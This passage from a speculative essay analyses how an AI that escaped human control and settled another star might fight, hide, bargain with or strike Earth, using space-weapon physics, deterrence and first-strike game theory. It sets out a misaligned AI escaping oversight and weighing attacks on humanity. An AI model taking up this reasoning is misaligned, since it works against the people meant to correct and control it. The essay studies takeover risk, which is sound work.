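*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, raises the same problem but overstates it, calling for an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least 1,000 times wider than this spot requires. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that beams work between stars but spread too much to be useful between galaxies. Its figures don't support that conclusion, because they make the spots from a one-kilometre array 1,000 times too wide and the light therefore a million times too weak.

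Even a smaller array, 1,000 kilometres wide, would be dangerous if it could emit the Sun's entire output. At Andromeda's distance, its beam would spread to a spot 58 million kilometres across. Anything in that spot would receive about 100 times as much light as the Earth gets from the Sun, enough to heat a black sphere to around 900 kelvin. But no known mirror could handle so much power in so small an area, which is another reason to build a very wide array.

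Millidge's claim about projectiles holds up better. Suppose a one-tonne projectile is approaching at 0.9c, and a defender spots it by light that left it when it was one light-hour away. The projectile follows close behind that light, so the defender has only 400 seconds to act. If the defender fires a laser at once, the beam reaches the projectile with about 210 seconds left. Pushing the projectile 100 kilometres off course would then require a sideways speed of roughly 480 metres a second. Even with light pressure alone, the light hitting the projectile would need only about 1/350,000 of the projectile's energy. Much of the beam might miss, but vaporising part of the surface would push the projectile far harder than light pressure does.

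His conclusion about galaxies therefore still holds. The mistake about apertures made attacking look easier than it is, so correcting it favours the defender. His argument relies mainly on the targeting delay, which doesn't depend on the aperture.

### War between neighbouring stars

Nearby stars are a different matter. At 10 light-years, an array 385 kilometres wide would produce the 300-kilometre spot, so the apertures that Millidge mentions are ample. Dodging is also much less effective. Suppose a habitat drifts at one metre a second in a direction the attacker can't predict:

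| | Neighbouring stars | Neighbouring galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 light-years | 2.5 million light-years |
| Age of the targeting information when the beam hits | 20 years | 5 million years |
| Possible drift | 630,000 km | about 1,000 au |
| Shots needed to cover that area | 4.4 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time needed at 1,000 shots a second | 73 minutes | 9 million years |
| Longest warning of a 0.9c projectile | 13 months | 280,000 years |

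The rate of 1,000 shots a second is within the range Millidge considers possible for a K3 civilisation. A habitat near a star could still escape by moving faster, though this would use more propellant. The attacker would also first need to know roughly where the habitat was.

*Colder War* uses the example of nuclear submarines to explain why this kind of closeness can make a surprise attack attractive. Submarines anchored off an enemy's capital could destroy its government within half an hour, and there is no practical defence against more than a few missiles. A laser attack from a neighbouring star would give no warning, but the attacker would have to wait 10 years to see whether it had worked, and a dispersed defender could use that time to recover.

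Anders Sandberg also thinks the danger of war depends on distance, and suggests in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age* that it may rise and fall more than once. Attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit, where everything is close together and moving fast. People become harder to hit as they spread out through the Solar System. War may become more likely again once civilisations can travel easily between stars, because whole planetary systems come within reach. War across a galaxy might take too long to be practical, and on the largest scales the expansion of the universe keeps enemies apart. These were quick remarks in conversation, and Sandberg calls the matter very unclear.

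*3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that attackers from another star would have a strong advantage for roughly the first 20 years after a colony's arrival. Once both sides have Dyson swarms, a defender could hold off an attack using about a fifth as much energy as the attacker, or perhaps only a twentieth. The essay argues that a defender can surround its star with debris that absorbs the first shots, react without delay and repair damage with few resources. The ratios are the author's opinion, not the result of a calculation. The 20-year estimate also looks short, because a colony that started with 1 megawatt and doubled its power every year would have only about 1 terawatt by then.

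### One star against many

Millidge assumes that an aligned expansion and a rogue colony would be about equally strong, but they might not be. If defending takes a fifth as much energy as attacking, a colony with one star could hold off the full output of five stars, and if it takes a twentieth as much, the colony could hold off the output of twenty. An aligned expansion that controlled 100 stars could overwhelm the colony with a little over 5 percent of their output in the first case and a little over 20 percent in the second.

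A colony that depends on one star also can't hide its main source of power. Its solar collectors have to surround the star, and everyone knows where the star is. The attacker could light up the whole swarm without aiming at anything in particular. Suppose the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, 5.8 × 10¹⁰ metres, and the attacker spreads a beam as powerful as the Sun over a disc of that radius:

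3.8 × 10²⁶ / (π × (5.8 × 10¹⁰)²) ≈ 36,000 watts per square metre

That is about four times the sunlight already falling on the collectors. Thin black collectors facing the beam would warm from about 530 to 800 kelvin, which might ruin their electronics. A beam ten times as powerful would heat them to about 1,300 kelvin, more than enough to melt aluminium. If the attacker converted a sixth of the starlight it collected into the beam, it would need about sixty full Dyson swarms to power this stronger beam. The colony could fire back, but with the power of only one swarm.

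The colony could protect itself by removing hydrogen from its star and burning it in scattered habitats, as Millidge recommends. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts that this will begin at least a century after the first primitive swarm, because lifting material off a star takes so much energy. Until then, a colony with a mature swarm might be easier to damage than its power suggests.

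To hold sixty times as many stars as a colony with only one, the aligned expansion would need to settle nearly every star within 16 light-years of the Sun and build a full swarm at each, assuming a density of about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years. That would take about a century if its frontier moved at 0.33c and its industries doubled every year. But a rogue colony with the same technology would be settling stars too, and if it had started earlier, it might have more of them. The aligned side would get a large advantage only if the colony spread more slowly or stopped spreading.

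### Survivors and retaliation

A colony could survive the destruction of its swarm. One remaining machine with a megawatt of power, hidden among comets far from the star, could rebuild the whole swarm in 68 years if it doubled its industrial capacity every year. An attacker would therefore have to search the entire system and keep watching it.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses the problem of survivors to argue that interstellar attacks are a bad gamble. He has alien civilisations in mind, but says that the argument also applies to colonies and their home worlds. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anybody else. Korhonen multiplies the four chances together:

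chance of punishment = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.185

Even with 95 percent confidence in each step, the attacker has nearly a one in five chance of being attacked in return, and with 90 percent confidence the chance is 34 percent. If the rogue colony has no allies and nobody else is watching, the last factor drops out, and the chances fall to 14 and 27 percent respectively.

The threat of retaliation could still discourage an attack. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne craft at half the speed of light carries the energy of about 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, half the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. He suggests that threatening to destroy between 1 and 10 percent of what the attacker has might be enough to deter it. An established colony could therefore be safe from a much stronger opponent if most of that opponent's people still lived on a few planets.

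Deterrence would do little to protect a new colony, though, because the colony would have no launcher to retaliate with. Even if it could retaliate, it would deter humans less if they believed it would attack them anyway, since holding back would then only gain them time. Korhonen's attackers don't know whether their neighbours are hostile, whereas humans would already have fought the AI that sent the seed.

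### Containment

If humans couldn't remove the colony, they might still be able to stop it from spreading. Korhonen suggests that an attacker could leave automated sentinels in the target system to destroy survivors and warn of retaliation, though he notes that the attack would then need far more resources and be much more complicated. Sentinels could also watch for new launchers. If a large laser began heating up, they would see it within minutes or hours, while observers at another star would have to wait years for the light to reach them.

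*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* discusses how a galaxy might defend itself against replicators and points out the main weakness of this plan, which is that a single missed probe can start the spread again. If the sentinels stop 99.9 percent of probes and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one probe gets through is 3 percent for thirty probes and 63 percent for a thousand.

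A missed probe would do much less harm if humans or their machines had already settled the stars around the colony. Its seed would arrive with about a megawatt of power in a system that already had industry, so the rogue AI would now face the defender's advantage. At the stellar density given above, about 120 stars lie within 20 light-years of a colony, and the aligned expansion would have to settle and monitor all of them.

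An aligned expansion might not arrive before the colony spreads. If a colony 10 light-years from Earth waits 10 years after the first seed arrives and then launches probes at 0.5c, they reach stars 10 light-years beyond it 30 years after the seed's arrival. Humans who wait for news of that arrival and then launch at 0.9c reach a star on the far side, 20 light-years from Earth, about two years after the colony's probes. If the colony waits 500 years instead of 10 before launching, humans get there nearly five centuries before its probes.

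### Bargaining

Humans and the colony might also agree not to fight. Millidge leaves diplomacy out of his analysis, but Wiblin suggests that a civilisation with a specific aim, such as stopping another from doing something, could often achieve it with fewer resources by negotiation or trade than by war.

Suppose humans would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war over a star, and each side would lose the equivalent of 20 percent of the star's value by fighting, whoever won. These numbers are invented. Fighting would be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 of the star to the humans and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the colony. Both sides would do better with any settlement that gave the humans between 50 and 90 percent of the star's value. They might divide the star's energy, or the colony might keep the star and give up its launchers.

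Such an agreement would be hard to enforce on either side. Korhonen assumes that a civilisation can do little to verify a distant neighbour's promises without visiting. The colony's growth during negotiations makes the problem worse. At 10 light-years, an offer and its answer take 20 years, during which a colony that doubles every year becomes about a million times more powerful. The colony would have a strong reason to prolong the negotiations until it could demand better terms, and humans would have a reason to strike before then.

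American planners faced a similar temptation. According to Korhonen, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower in 1954 on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious menace. The United States didn't do so, partly because the Soviet Union could already retaliate, whereas a colony in its first few years could not.

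An agreement would be more stable if the colony let human inspectors or their machines live in its system, with enough force to destroy any launcher the colony began to build. An AI with a satiable goal might accept this, since one secure star could give it nearly everything it wanted. An AI with an unbounded goal would be giving up far more, and might agree only if it expected to lose a war. Humans could offer to spend some of their resources on its goal, for example by making paperclips at a few of their stars. But an AI still on Earth that knew humans would make such offers would have one more reason to launch a seed.

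## Would the escaped AI come back to attack Earth?

A rogue colony could threaten Earth within a few decades of its founding if its industry doubled every year. A planet is much easier to hit than a fleeing probe because it can't dodge. Whether the AI would attack depends mainly on how much it feared humans and whether it thought a single strike could stop them from retaliating.

### Reasons to return

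Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives three reasons why misaligned AI systems that take over the Earth might kill people: to win or keep power, as a side effect of industry that wrecks the environment, or because they want to. Its guess is that about half of all people would die. An AI that failed to take over and escaped to another star is in a different position, but any of the three reasons could still bring it back.

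The strongest of these reasons is to keep power, because humans could build a rival superintelligence. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. An AI 10 light-years away would see a rival project at least ten years late. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI with a satiable goal might worry about a rival, because the rival might want the same star. Korhonen thinks that civilisations confined to one or a few worlds have the most reason to fear others, since a single attack could destroy them. Both humanity and a young AI colony would be in that position.

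The Sun's energy is a weaker motive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose 0.000000045 percent of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He expects it to refuse, just as a man with $170 billion would refuse to give a stranger $77. But that AI is already at the Sun, while an escaped AI would have to fight a war to get there and could claim any other star by sending one seed.

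The argument that an AI would use up the Earth to start expanding sooner has the same limitation, because an AI at another star would have other material closer at hand. In the *Transcript* of a discussion on the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky makes this argument when a listener asks why an AI couldn't just blast off and leave us alone.

The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), wants to speed up the development of space so that humans and AI systems compete less for scarce resources. Space is hostile to humans but much less so to robots. His plan would work only while there are unclaimed stars within reach. A fleet whose frontier moved at 0.33c would reach every star within 20 light-years of its first colony in about 60 years, after which the Sun might be the only nearby star the AI didn't own.

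The AI's probes could also do harm unintentionally. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) compares an expanding civilisation to a construction crew that demolishes an anthill, and adds that the civilisation's probes may be less careful than their makers. An AI from Earth would know that the solar system is inhabited, but a colony whose goals had drifted might not care.

Finally, the AI's goal might include harming humans. Redwood Research suggests that an AI could acquire preferences about people because they are so prominent in its training, though it estimates only about an 8 percent chance that a wish to kill would cause many deaths after a takeover. Such an AI might send berserker probes to Earth even if other stars were unclaimed, because humans live here.

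### A projectile at 0.9c

The simplest weapon is a probe that doesn't brake. At 0.9c, a one-tonne projectile carries the energy of about 28 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of TNT, more than four times Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear weapons. If humans see the launch, they have some warning, but a projectile launched from 10 light-years away arrives only about 1.1 years after the light from its launch.

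| Speed | Energy per tonne | Warning from 10 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 0.44 gigatonnes | 40 years |
| 0.5c | 3.3 gigatonnes | 10 years |
| 0.9c | 28 gigatonnes | 13 months |
| 0.99c | 131 gigatonnes | 37 days |

A projectile with a frontal area of 0.1 square metres would run into about a tonne of air and release most of its energy in the atmosphere as heat and radiation. It could devastate a large region but would not end humanity. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released roughly 100,000 gigatonnes of TNT equivalent, and matching that would take a 3,600-tonne projectile at 0.9c. A colony with a full Dyson swarm as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg's could supply the energy in seven thousandths of a second, so the energy requirement would not protect the Earth for long.

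Even then, some people might survive in shelters or in space. Korhonen calculates that five thousand survivors, growing by 1 percent a year, would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. Growth at that rate would actually take about 1,400 years, but the attacker would still gain very little time by the standards of interstellar expansion.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Humans would get the 13 months of warning only if they were watching the right star. A magnetic launcher that was 50 percent efficient would give off about 1,800 terawatts of heat for 17 hours. From 10 light-years away, the James Webb Space Telescope would collect about 20 photons a second from this heat, and might detect them if the launcher extended far enough from the star's glare. An AI that wanted to surprise humans would use a magnetic launcher rather than a laser, because any laser light that missed the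 sail would head straight towards Earth and make the launch easier to spot.

If nobody noticed the launch, the warning would be very short. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of a Daedalus-type craft travelling at 0.12c when it was 10 to 20 au away, which would give 12 to 24 hours of warning. A projectile at 0.9c, detected at the same distance, would arrive 9 to 18 minutes after detection. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a faster vessel, with a γ of about 10,000, whose signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. Defenders could hit it only if they predicted its path exactly.

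### Planets and scattered habitats

To hit the Earth from 10 light-years away, the AI would have to predict where the planet will be 21 years after the moment shown in its latest picture. That is easy, because astronomers can already calculate the Earth's position decades ahead to within a few kilometres. Aiming is harder, because a sideways error of two centimetres a second at launch would make an unguided projectile miss. The projectile would have to steer, but only slightly. A month before impact, changing its sideways speed by 0.4 metres a second would move the point of arrival by 1,000 kilometres.

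Drifting space habitats are much harder targets. The AI would need at least one projectile for every habitat, and each projectile would have to find its target with its own sensors. If each attack had a 99 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of 100 habitats would be 37 percent. For 1,000 habitats, it would be about 1 in 23,000.

Defenders of the Earth would have one advantage over the humans who tried to shoot down the fleeing probe. They would know roughly where to wait, because the projectile must reach the Earth however much it swerves on the way.

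Deflecting the projectile at the last moment would be very hard. With 210 seconds left, it would need a sideways speed of 30 kilometres a second to miss the Earth completely. It would be easier to break it up early and let the pieces spread. At 0.9c, hitting a single gram of gravel would release as much energy as about 28,000 tonnes of TNT. If the projectile absorbed all of that energy one au from the Earth, nine minutes before impact, its debris would fly apart at roughly 210 kilometres a second and cover a disc 18 times as wide as the planet, so only about 1/330 of it would hit.

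The difficulty is putting a gram in the projectile's path. To have one gram, on average, in every tenth of a square metre across a disc as wide as the Earth, the defenders would need 1.3 billion tonnes of gravel, about the mass of an asteroid a kilometre across. If they could track the projectile to within 10 kilometres, about 3,000 tonnes would be enough. Seeing the launch would help a great deal because it would tell them when the gravel had to be in place, but they would still need a space industry to put it there.

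### Could the AI out-build the defenders?

Otto Barten's *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post he calls a quick draft, considers a world with several superintelligent AI systems, some of which defend humanity. A defensive AI might stay on Earth because it obeyed a police force or government that had no interest in settling space. If a hostile AI then escaped into space and built a large enough weapon, the defenders would lose. Barten's examples are a laser beam wider than the Earth and a redirected meteorite.

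From this he derives a "minimum viable defense theorem". If gathering resources can give one side a decisive advantage, the defenders must gather enough to beat any weapon someone could build from what remains. He applies the same argument to science, saying the defenders must discover enough to withstand any weapon that depends on what they haven't discovered. He thinks this might be a reason to pause AI development, or to align defensive AI with institutions that do intend to expand into space.

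The laser is more practical than it sounds, even from another star. From 10 light-years away, an array 18 kilometres wide could produce a spot as wide as the Earth. Doubling the light Earth receives would take about 174,000 terawatts, less than half a billionth of the output of a star like the Sun. This would eventually raise the average temperature by about 50 °C, before counting any feedback from extra water vapour. The beam would arrive without warning. Defenders could block it with a sheet of foil as wide as the Earth, weighing about 130 million tonnes at one gram per square metre. But a colony with a full Dyson swarm could send hundreds of millions of times as much light, which no foil could withstand.

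A commenter objects that Earth would have the advantage at first, because large, thin structures in space are fragile and an AI on Earth could wreck a giant laser with a cheap projectile. The commenter accepts that this would change later, since a Dyson swarm can collect far more energy than anyone could produce on Earth. Barten tends to agree, but replies that the hostile AI could build farther away.

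How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast the colony grows. If it started with 1 megawatt and doubled its power every year, it would have more power than the world uses today after 24 years, and more than all the sunlight that falls on the Earth after 37. Barten's reply is strong at 10 light-years, because the defenders would first have to find the laser, and their projectile would take 11 years to reach it.

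However, he proposes his "theorem" without proving it. The defenders only need to withstand what the AI could have built by a given date, not match the resources of the whole galaxy, as the theorem would require if taken literally. His argument also assumes that humans don't settle space effectively, whereas in the story of the cornered AI they already have mines and factories on the Moon and the asteroids. It does follow from his argument that people who stay on the ground can't defend themselves indefinitely.

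### Is hunting a stable strategy?

The best-known argument for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which the galaxy is like a forest full of hidden hunters. A civilisation that finds another can't be sure of its intentions, and a weak neighbour may become dangerous within a few centuries, so the safest course is to destroy it at once and stay quiet. Andrews, in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, describes this as one proposed explanation for why nobody has found aliens. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* gives an extreme example of how suddenly a threat could emerge. People aboard a vessel flying towards the Earth with a γ of about 10,000 would see our civilisation's whole 10,000-year history in less than a year, which would give them a strong motive to hide or to send berserkers.

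*Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), applied game theory to the scenario of deadly probes. As a separate illustration, suppose a rogue colony and humanity are in a two-player game where each decides whether to strike without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the colony's chance of survival, and humanity faces the same odds.

| | Humans hold back | Humans strike |
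|---|---|---|
| Colony holds back | 100% | 10% |
| Colony strikes | 73% | 40% |

The 73 percent figure is based on a 27 percent chance of fatal retaliation, which Korhonen's formula gives for an attacker with no witnesses and 90 percent confidence in each step. The 10 and 40 percent figures are invented.

A pair of choices is stable if neither side would gain by changing its own. Here, striking is stable, because holding back against an enemy that strikes would cut the colony's chances from 40 to 10 percent. Holding back is also stable, and much better for both. If x is the chance that humans will strike, the colony should strike when:

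0.30x > 0.27(1 − x), or x > 47 percent

A colony founded by an AI that humans had tried to delete could easily believe that. Now suppose humans have spread out, so that a colony that strikes has only a 20 percent chance of surviving if humans hold back and a 15 percent chance if humans strike too. The colony should then strike only if it is at least 94 percent sure that humans will strike. Dispersal protects people mainly by making a first strike less useful.

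*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) describes the bad outcome of contact between humans and aliens as a Hobbesian trap, in which two sides destroy each other out of mutual distrust. Part of the concern is that aliens and humans might be unable to translate each other's messages. A rogue AI would have learned human languages in training, so it could make offers and threats that humans would understand but might not believe.

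According to Korhonen, American advocates of preventive war in the 1950s also argued that any war with some chance of happening will eventually happen and that weapons keep getting more destructive, so it is better to fight early. This assumes that the danger never fades. If the chance of war stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of war within a century is 63 percent. If the yearly chance halves every decade, perhaps because both sides disperse, the total chance of war never exceeds about 14 percent.

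### Unseen third parties

The two-player game leaves out anybody else who might be watching. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen earlier analyses of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players. He asks how well the case for striking holds if an unobserved party might attack the striker, help it, or attack its target.

In his main example, the target is certain to attack. The striker survives each step with a probability of 0.9 if nobody attacks it, its own strike works 90 percent of the time, and the target's attacks work 99 percent of the time. Over three steps, the expected number of steps at whose start the striker is still there is:

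after striking: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 2.63

after doing nothing: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.01 ≈ 1.91

Striking gains 0.72 of a step. A third party that punished the strike but would have helped a peaceful neighbour could reverse that, costing the striker up to 0.9 of a step. Striking is therefore the better choice under every possible belief about third parties only if the chance that one acts is at most:

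0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9) ≈ 44.5 percent

With six later steps instead of two, the limit falls to about 40 percent, and with 200 it falls to about 4 percent. If third parties are far enough away that their replies take five steps to arrive instead of one, the six-step limit rises to 77 percent. Above the limit, some beliefs about the third parties favour striking and others don't, so the attacker can't justify a strike from what it knows about the target alone. Dam does not show that striking is usually a mistake.

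A strike might even protect the striker from a strong attacker by drawing in a weak one. If the weak attacker arrives first, the strong one may expect to find nothing left and go elsewhere.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that finding one alien civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist, and that something may be preventing them from attacking one another. That reasoning doesn't apply to a rogue AI and humanity. They come from the same planet, so neither can infer from the other's existence how common civilisations are.

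The AI would have more reason to worry about people it hadn't noticed. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses to an attack are offshoots of the victim's own civilisation. Humans could have sent out expeditions since the AI left, and the light from those launches might not have reached it yet. The AI's own colonies might also disagree about which of them should risk attacking. Dam notes that *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) treats the strike as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if somebody attacks but each would prefer somebody else to do it. Colonies with identical goals would have less reason to wait for one another.

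### When would an attack be likely?

The table shows how long after the seed's arrival a colony would have enough energy for each kind of attack. It assumes that the colony starts with 1 megawatt, saves up a year's energy for each projectile launch and loses half the energy in the launcher or laser. Building the weapon would take extra time, and the attack would then take 10 or 11 years to reach Earth from 10 light-years away.

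| Doubling time | One tonne at 0.9c | 3,600 tonnes at 0.9c | Doubling the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 years | 17 years | 19 years |
| 1 year | 23 years | 35 years | 38 years |
| 5 years | 110 years | 170 years | 190 years |
| 52 years (Freitas's factory) | 1,200 years | 1,800 years | 2,000 years |

The colony would have the strongest motive to remove humanity in its first decades, when it would be least able to do so. Firing a single projectile at Earth would not end the threat from humanity, and it would reveal that the colony had survived and was hostile. Hiding would make more sense, especially for an AI with a goal it could fully satisfy, unless humans already knew where the colony was and had sent a fleet.

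The danger would be greatest while the colony could cripple humanity by attacking Earth because most people and industry were still there. If the colony doubled every year, this period could begin about 50 years after the seed arrived and last until humans had enough independent settlements to survive an attack and retaliate, perhaps a century or two later. At the growth rate of Freitas's factory, the colony would take about 2,000 years to become that dangerous, which would give humans ample time to spread out or attack it first.

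Later still, an AI with an unbounded goal might want the Sun because it had run out of other nearby stars. It would then be attacking a settled region that had probably had centuries to prepare, and defenders with mature industries would have the advantage. But if humans had stayed on Earth, they would be as easy to hit as ever, and the AI could attack whenever it was ready.

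## What does the absence of alien probes tell us?

Nobody has found an alien probe or any trace of one. If self-replicating probes were easy to build, and some civilisation within reach had released a few, they should have arrived by now. Their absence could mean that a launch from Earth would fail, but this is weak evidence because there may never have been a civilisation close enough that launched any.

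The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens despite the universe having so many stars. Tipler and Sagan debated in the 1980s what it implies about whether aliens exist. It bears on the escape scenario because we also see no alien AIs that escaped their makers. If an AI had killed its makers, that would explain why we don't see the makers, but not why we don't see the AI.

### How many fleets should have arrived?

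Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation of intergalactic voyages to find how many galaxies could have sent probes here by now. They found about 2.6 million galaxies for probes that left at 0.5c two billion years ago, and 388 million for probes that left at 0.99c five billion years ago. Such early starts are plausible because, by one estimate they cite, three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

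The number of fleets that should have reached us is a product:

expected arrivals = galaxies in range × civilisations per galaxy × share that launch × chance that a launch succeeds

If the expected number of arrivals is three or more, and the launches are independent, the chance of seeing none is at most 5 percent. Suppose each of the 2.6 million galaxies produced one civilisation, and one in a hundred of those launched probes. Each of the roughly 26,000 launches would probably need a chance of success below 1 in 8,600 for none to have arrived. A launch from Earth would then look very unlikely to succeed. But if only one galaxy in a million produced a civilisation, we should expect about 0.03 launches at the same launch rate, and the absence of probes would be almost no evidence about whether they work.

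| Explanation for the silence | What it implies for a launch from Earth |
|---|---|
| Civilisations are very rare, or we are early | Launches may still be easy |
| Probes fail | A launch would probably fail too |
| Civilisations die before they can launch | Earth may not get as far as a launch |
| Builders decide not to launch | Little, since a rogue AI may decide differently |
| Probes are here unseen | Launches work, but something may stop ours |

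### Is anybody out there?

Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as the share of planets that develop life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, each of nine factors could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the average, 0.1, for all nine, each star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilisation, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

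"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the chance that we are alone using realistic ranges for the factors that determine how common civilizations are. The most uncertain factor is how often life begins, with a range spanning hundreds of powers of ten. Before accounting for the lack of evidence for aliens, the paper gives a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Failed searches for radio signals hardly change these figures. The absence of any settlement here raises them to 99.6 percent and 85 percent, but that calculation assumes that settlement is possible and that we would notice it.

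They conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible. A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let w be the chance, before looking at the sky, that probes work. Let c be the chance that somebody within reach would have launched them if they did. After we see nothing:

chance that probes work = w(1 − c) / (1 − wc)

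If w is 50 percent, the absence of probes lowers the chance that they work to 47 percent when c is 10 percent, but to 9 percent when c is 90 percent. If we count only the Milky Way and assume that every civilisation would launch probes, the 52 percent chance that the galaxy is empty makes c 48 percent, and the chance that probes work falls from 50 to 34 percent. Someone who starts out sure that the galaxy is full of life should therefore be much more sceptical about probes than someone who doesn't.

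The weak point in Sandberg and colleagues' argument is the enormous range of estimates for how often life begins. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about these early steps shrank below seven powers of ten. Finding life that began independently on another planet would greatly narrow that uncertainty and make the absence of alien probes stronger evidence that launches fail.

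Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar view by another route. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They treat the galaxy as a fixed number of seats, which civilisations occupy at one rate and vacate at another. If r is the first rate divided by the second, the share of occupied seats settles at:

F = r / (1 + r)

For the galaxy to be between 1 and 99 percent full, r must lie between about 0.01 and 99. Nobody knows r to within many powers of ten, so it would be a coincidence if it fell in that range. We should therefore expect the galaxy to be either nearly full or nearly empty, and it doesn't look full. A second argument is that a full galaxy is incompatible with Earth's history, most of which lacks even multicellular life, let alone a civilisation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if somebody had occupied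 the Earth a billion years ago, humans would probably not be here to study its history.

### Observers exist only where the probes have not been

Intelligent life can't evolve on a planet that berserker probes have already cleared of life. Imagine two universes, each with 1,000 planets on which intelligent life would eventually appear. In one, berserkers clear 990 of the planets before intelligent life appears. In the other, there are no berserkers. All the observers in both universes find their home planet untouched. Because of this observer selection effect, we can't tell from an untouched Earth which kind of universe we live in.

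Armstrong and Sandberg think their results make deadly probes a less likely explanation for the silence. Placing probes everywhere takes so few resources that berserkers would miss very few civilisations, yet we are still here, and in no special location. The selection effect weakens this argument, since only the civilisations they missed could ask the question. Some philosophers hold that we should expect to live in a universe with more observers, and they would still agree with Armstrong and Sandberg. On that view, our existence favours the safe universe in the example by 100 to 1. Other philosophers reject this principle, and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

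Evidence from distant galaxies doesn't have the same problem, because we could exist and still see berserkers, or any other fast-spreading machines, there. A survey of 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

But even this evidence is weaker for fast fleets. Suppose a fleet began to spread T years ago at speed v. Its light has reached everywhere within c × T, and the fleet has reached everywhere within v × T. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the share of visible fleets that would already be here is (v/c)³. That is 0.8 percent for a frontier moving at 0.2c, 12.5 percent at 0.5c and 73 percent at 0.9c. If slow fleets were common, we should see many that haven't arrived. Most fast fleets would arrive soon after their light, and if they prevent new civilisations from arising, any observers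 would have only a short time to see them before they arrive.

### Are humans early?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) base a model of the universe on this effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Their "grabby" aliens all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control and prevent others from arising there. An expanding rogue AI would fit this definition as well as any living species.

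The model assumes that evolution must pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n of them in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small, dim stars last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear around them, far in the future. Unless there are few hard steps and long-lived planets are mostly barren, more than 99 percent of advanced life should arise after today, which makes humans strangely early. Hanson and colleagues suggest this is because grabby aliens will eventually fill the universe, so any civilisation that evolves in empty space must do so before then.

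They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, the rate at which grabby aliens appear from the date at which we appeared, and the speed at which they expand from the fact that we see none. These estimates imply that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, that each civilisation will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that we would meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. At Armstrong and Sandberg's density of bright galaxies, territories of that size would have radii of about 400 million to 2.7 billion light-years. The nearest grabby civilisation would therefore have started roughly one to five billion light-years away.

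If the model is right, launches are easy, because other civilisations have made them, but expansion from Earth may still be unlikely. If grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations ever become grabby. That would be a low starting estimate for the chance that anybody, including a rogue AI, expands from Earth. The alternative is that quiet civilisations are very rare too.

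If dim stars are poor homes for life, humans aren't especially early, and there is nothing for the deadline to explain. Dim stars have strong flares, and the James Webb Space Telescope's first searches for air on two planets of the dim star Trappist-1 were not promising. Hanson and colleagues reply that such objections assume life can only arise in conditions like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for instance, might avoid most of these problems.

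### Fear and boredom

Corbet (2025) offers a less dramatic explanation in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*. He assumes that technology levels off not far above ours, and that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000. These civilisations could send out self-replicating probes, but fear that the probes would go "berserk". After meeting a few neighbours with similar technology, they also find that another visit isn't worth the risk.

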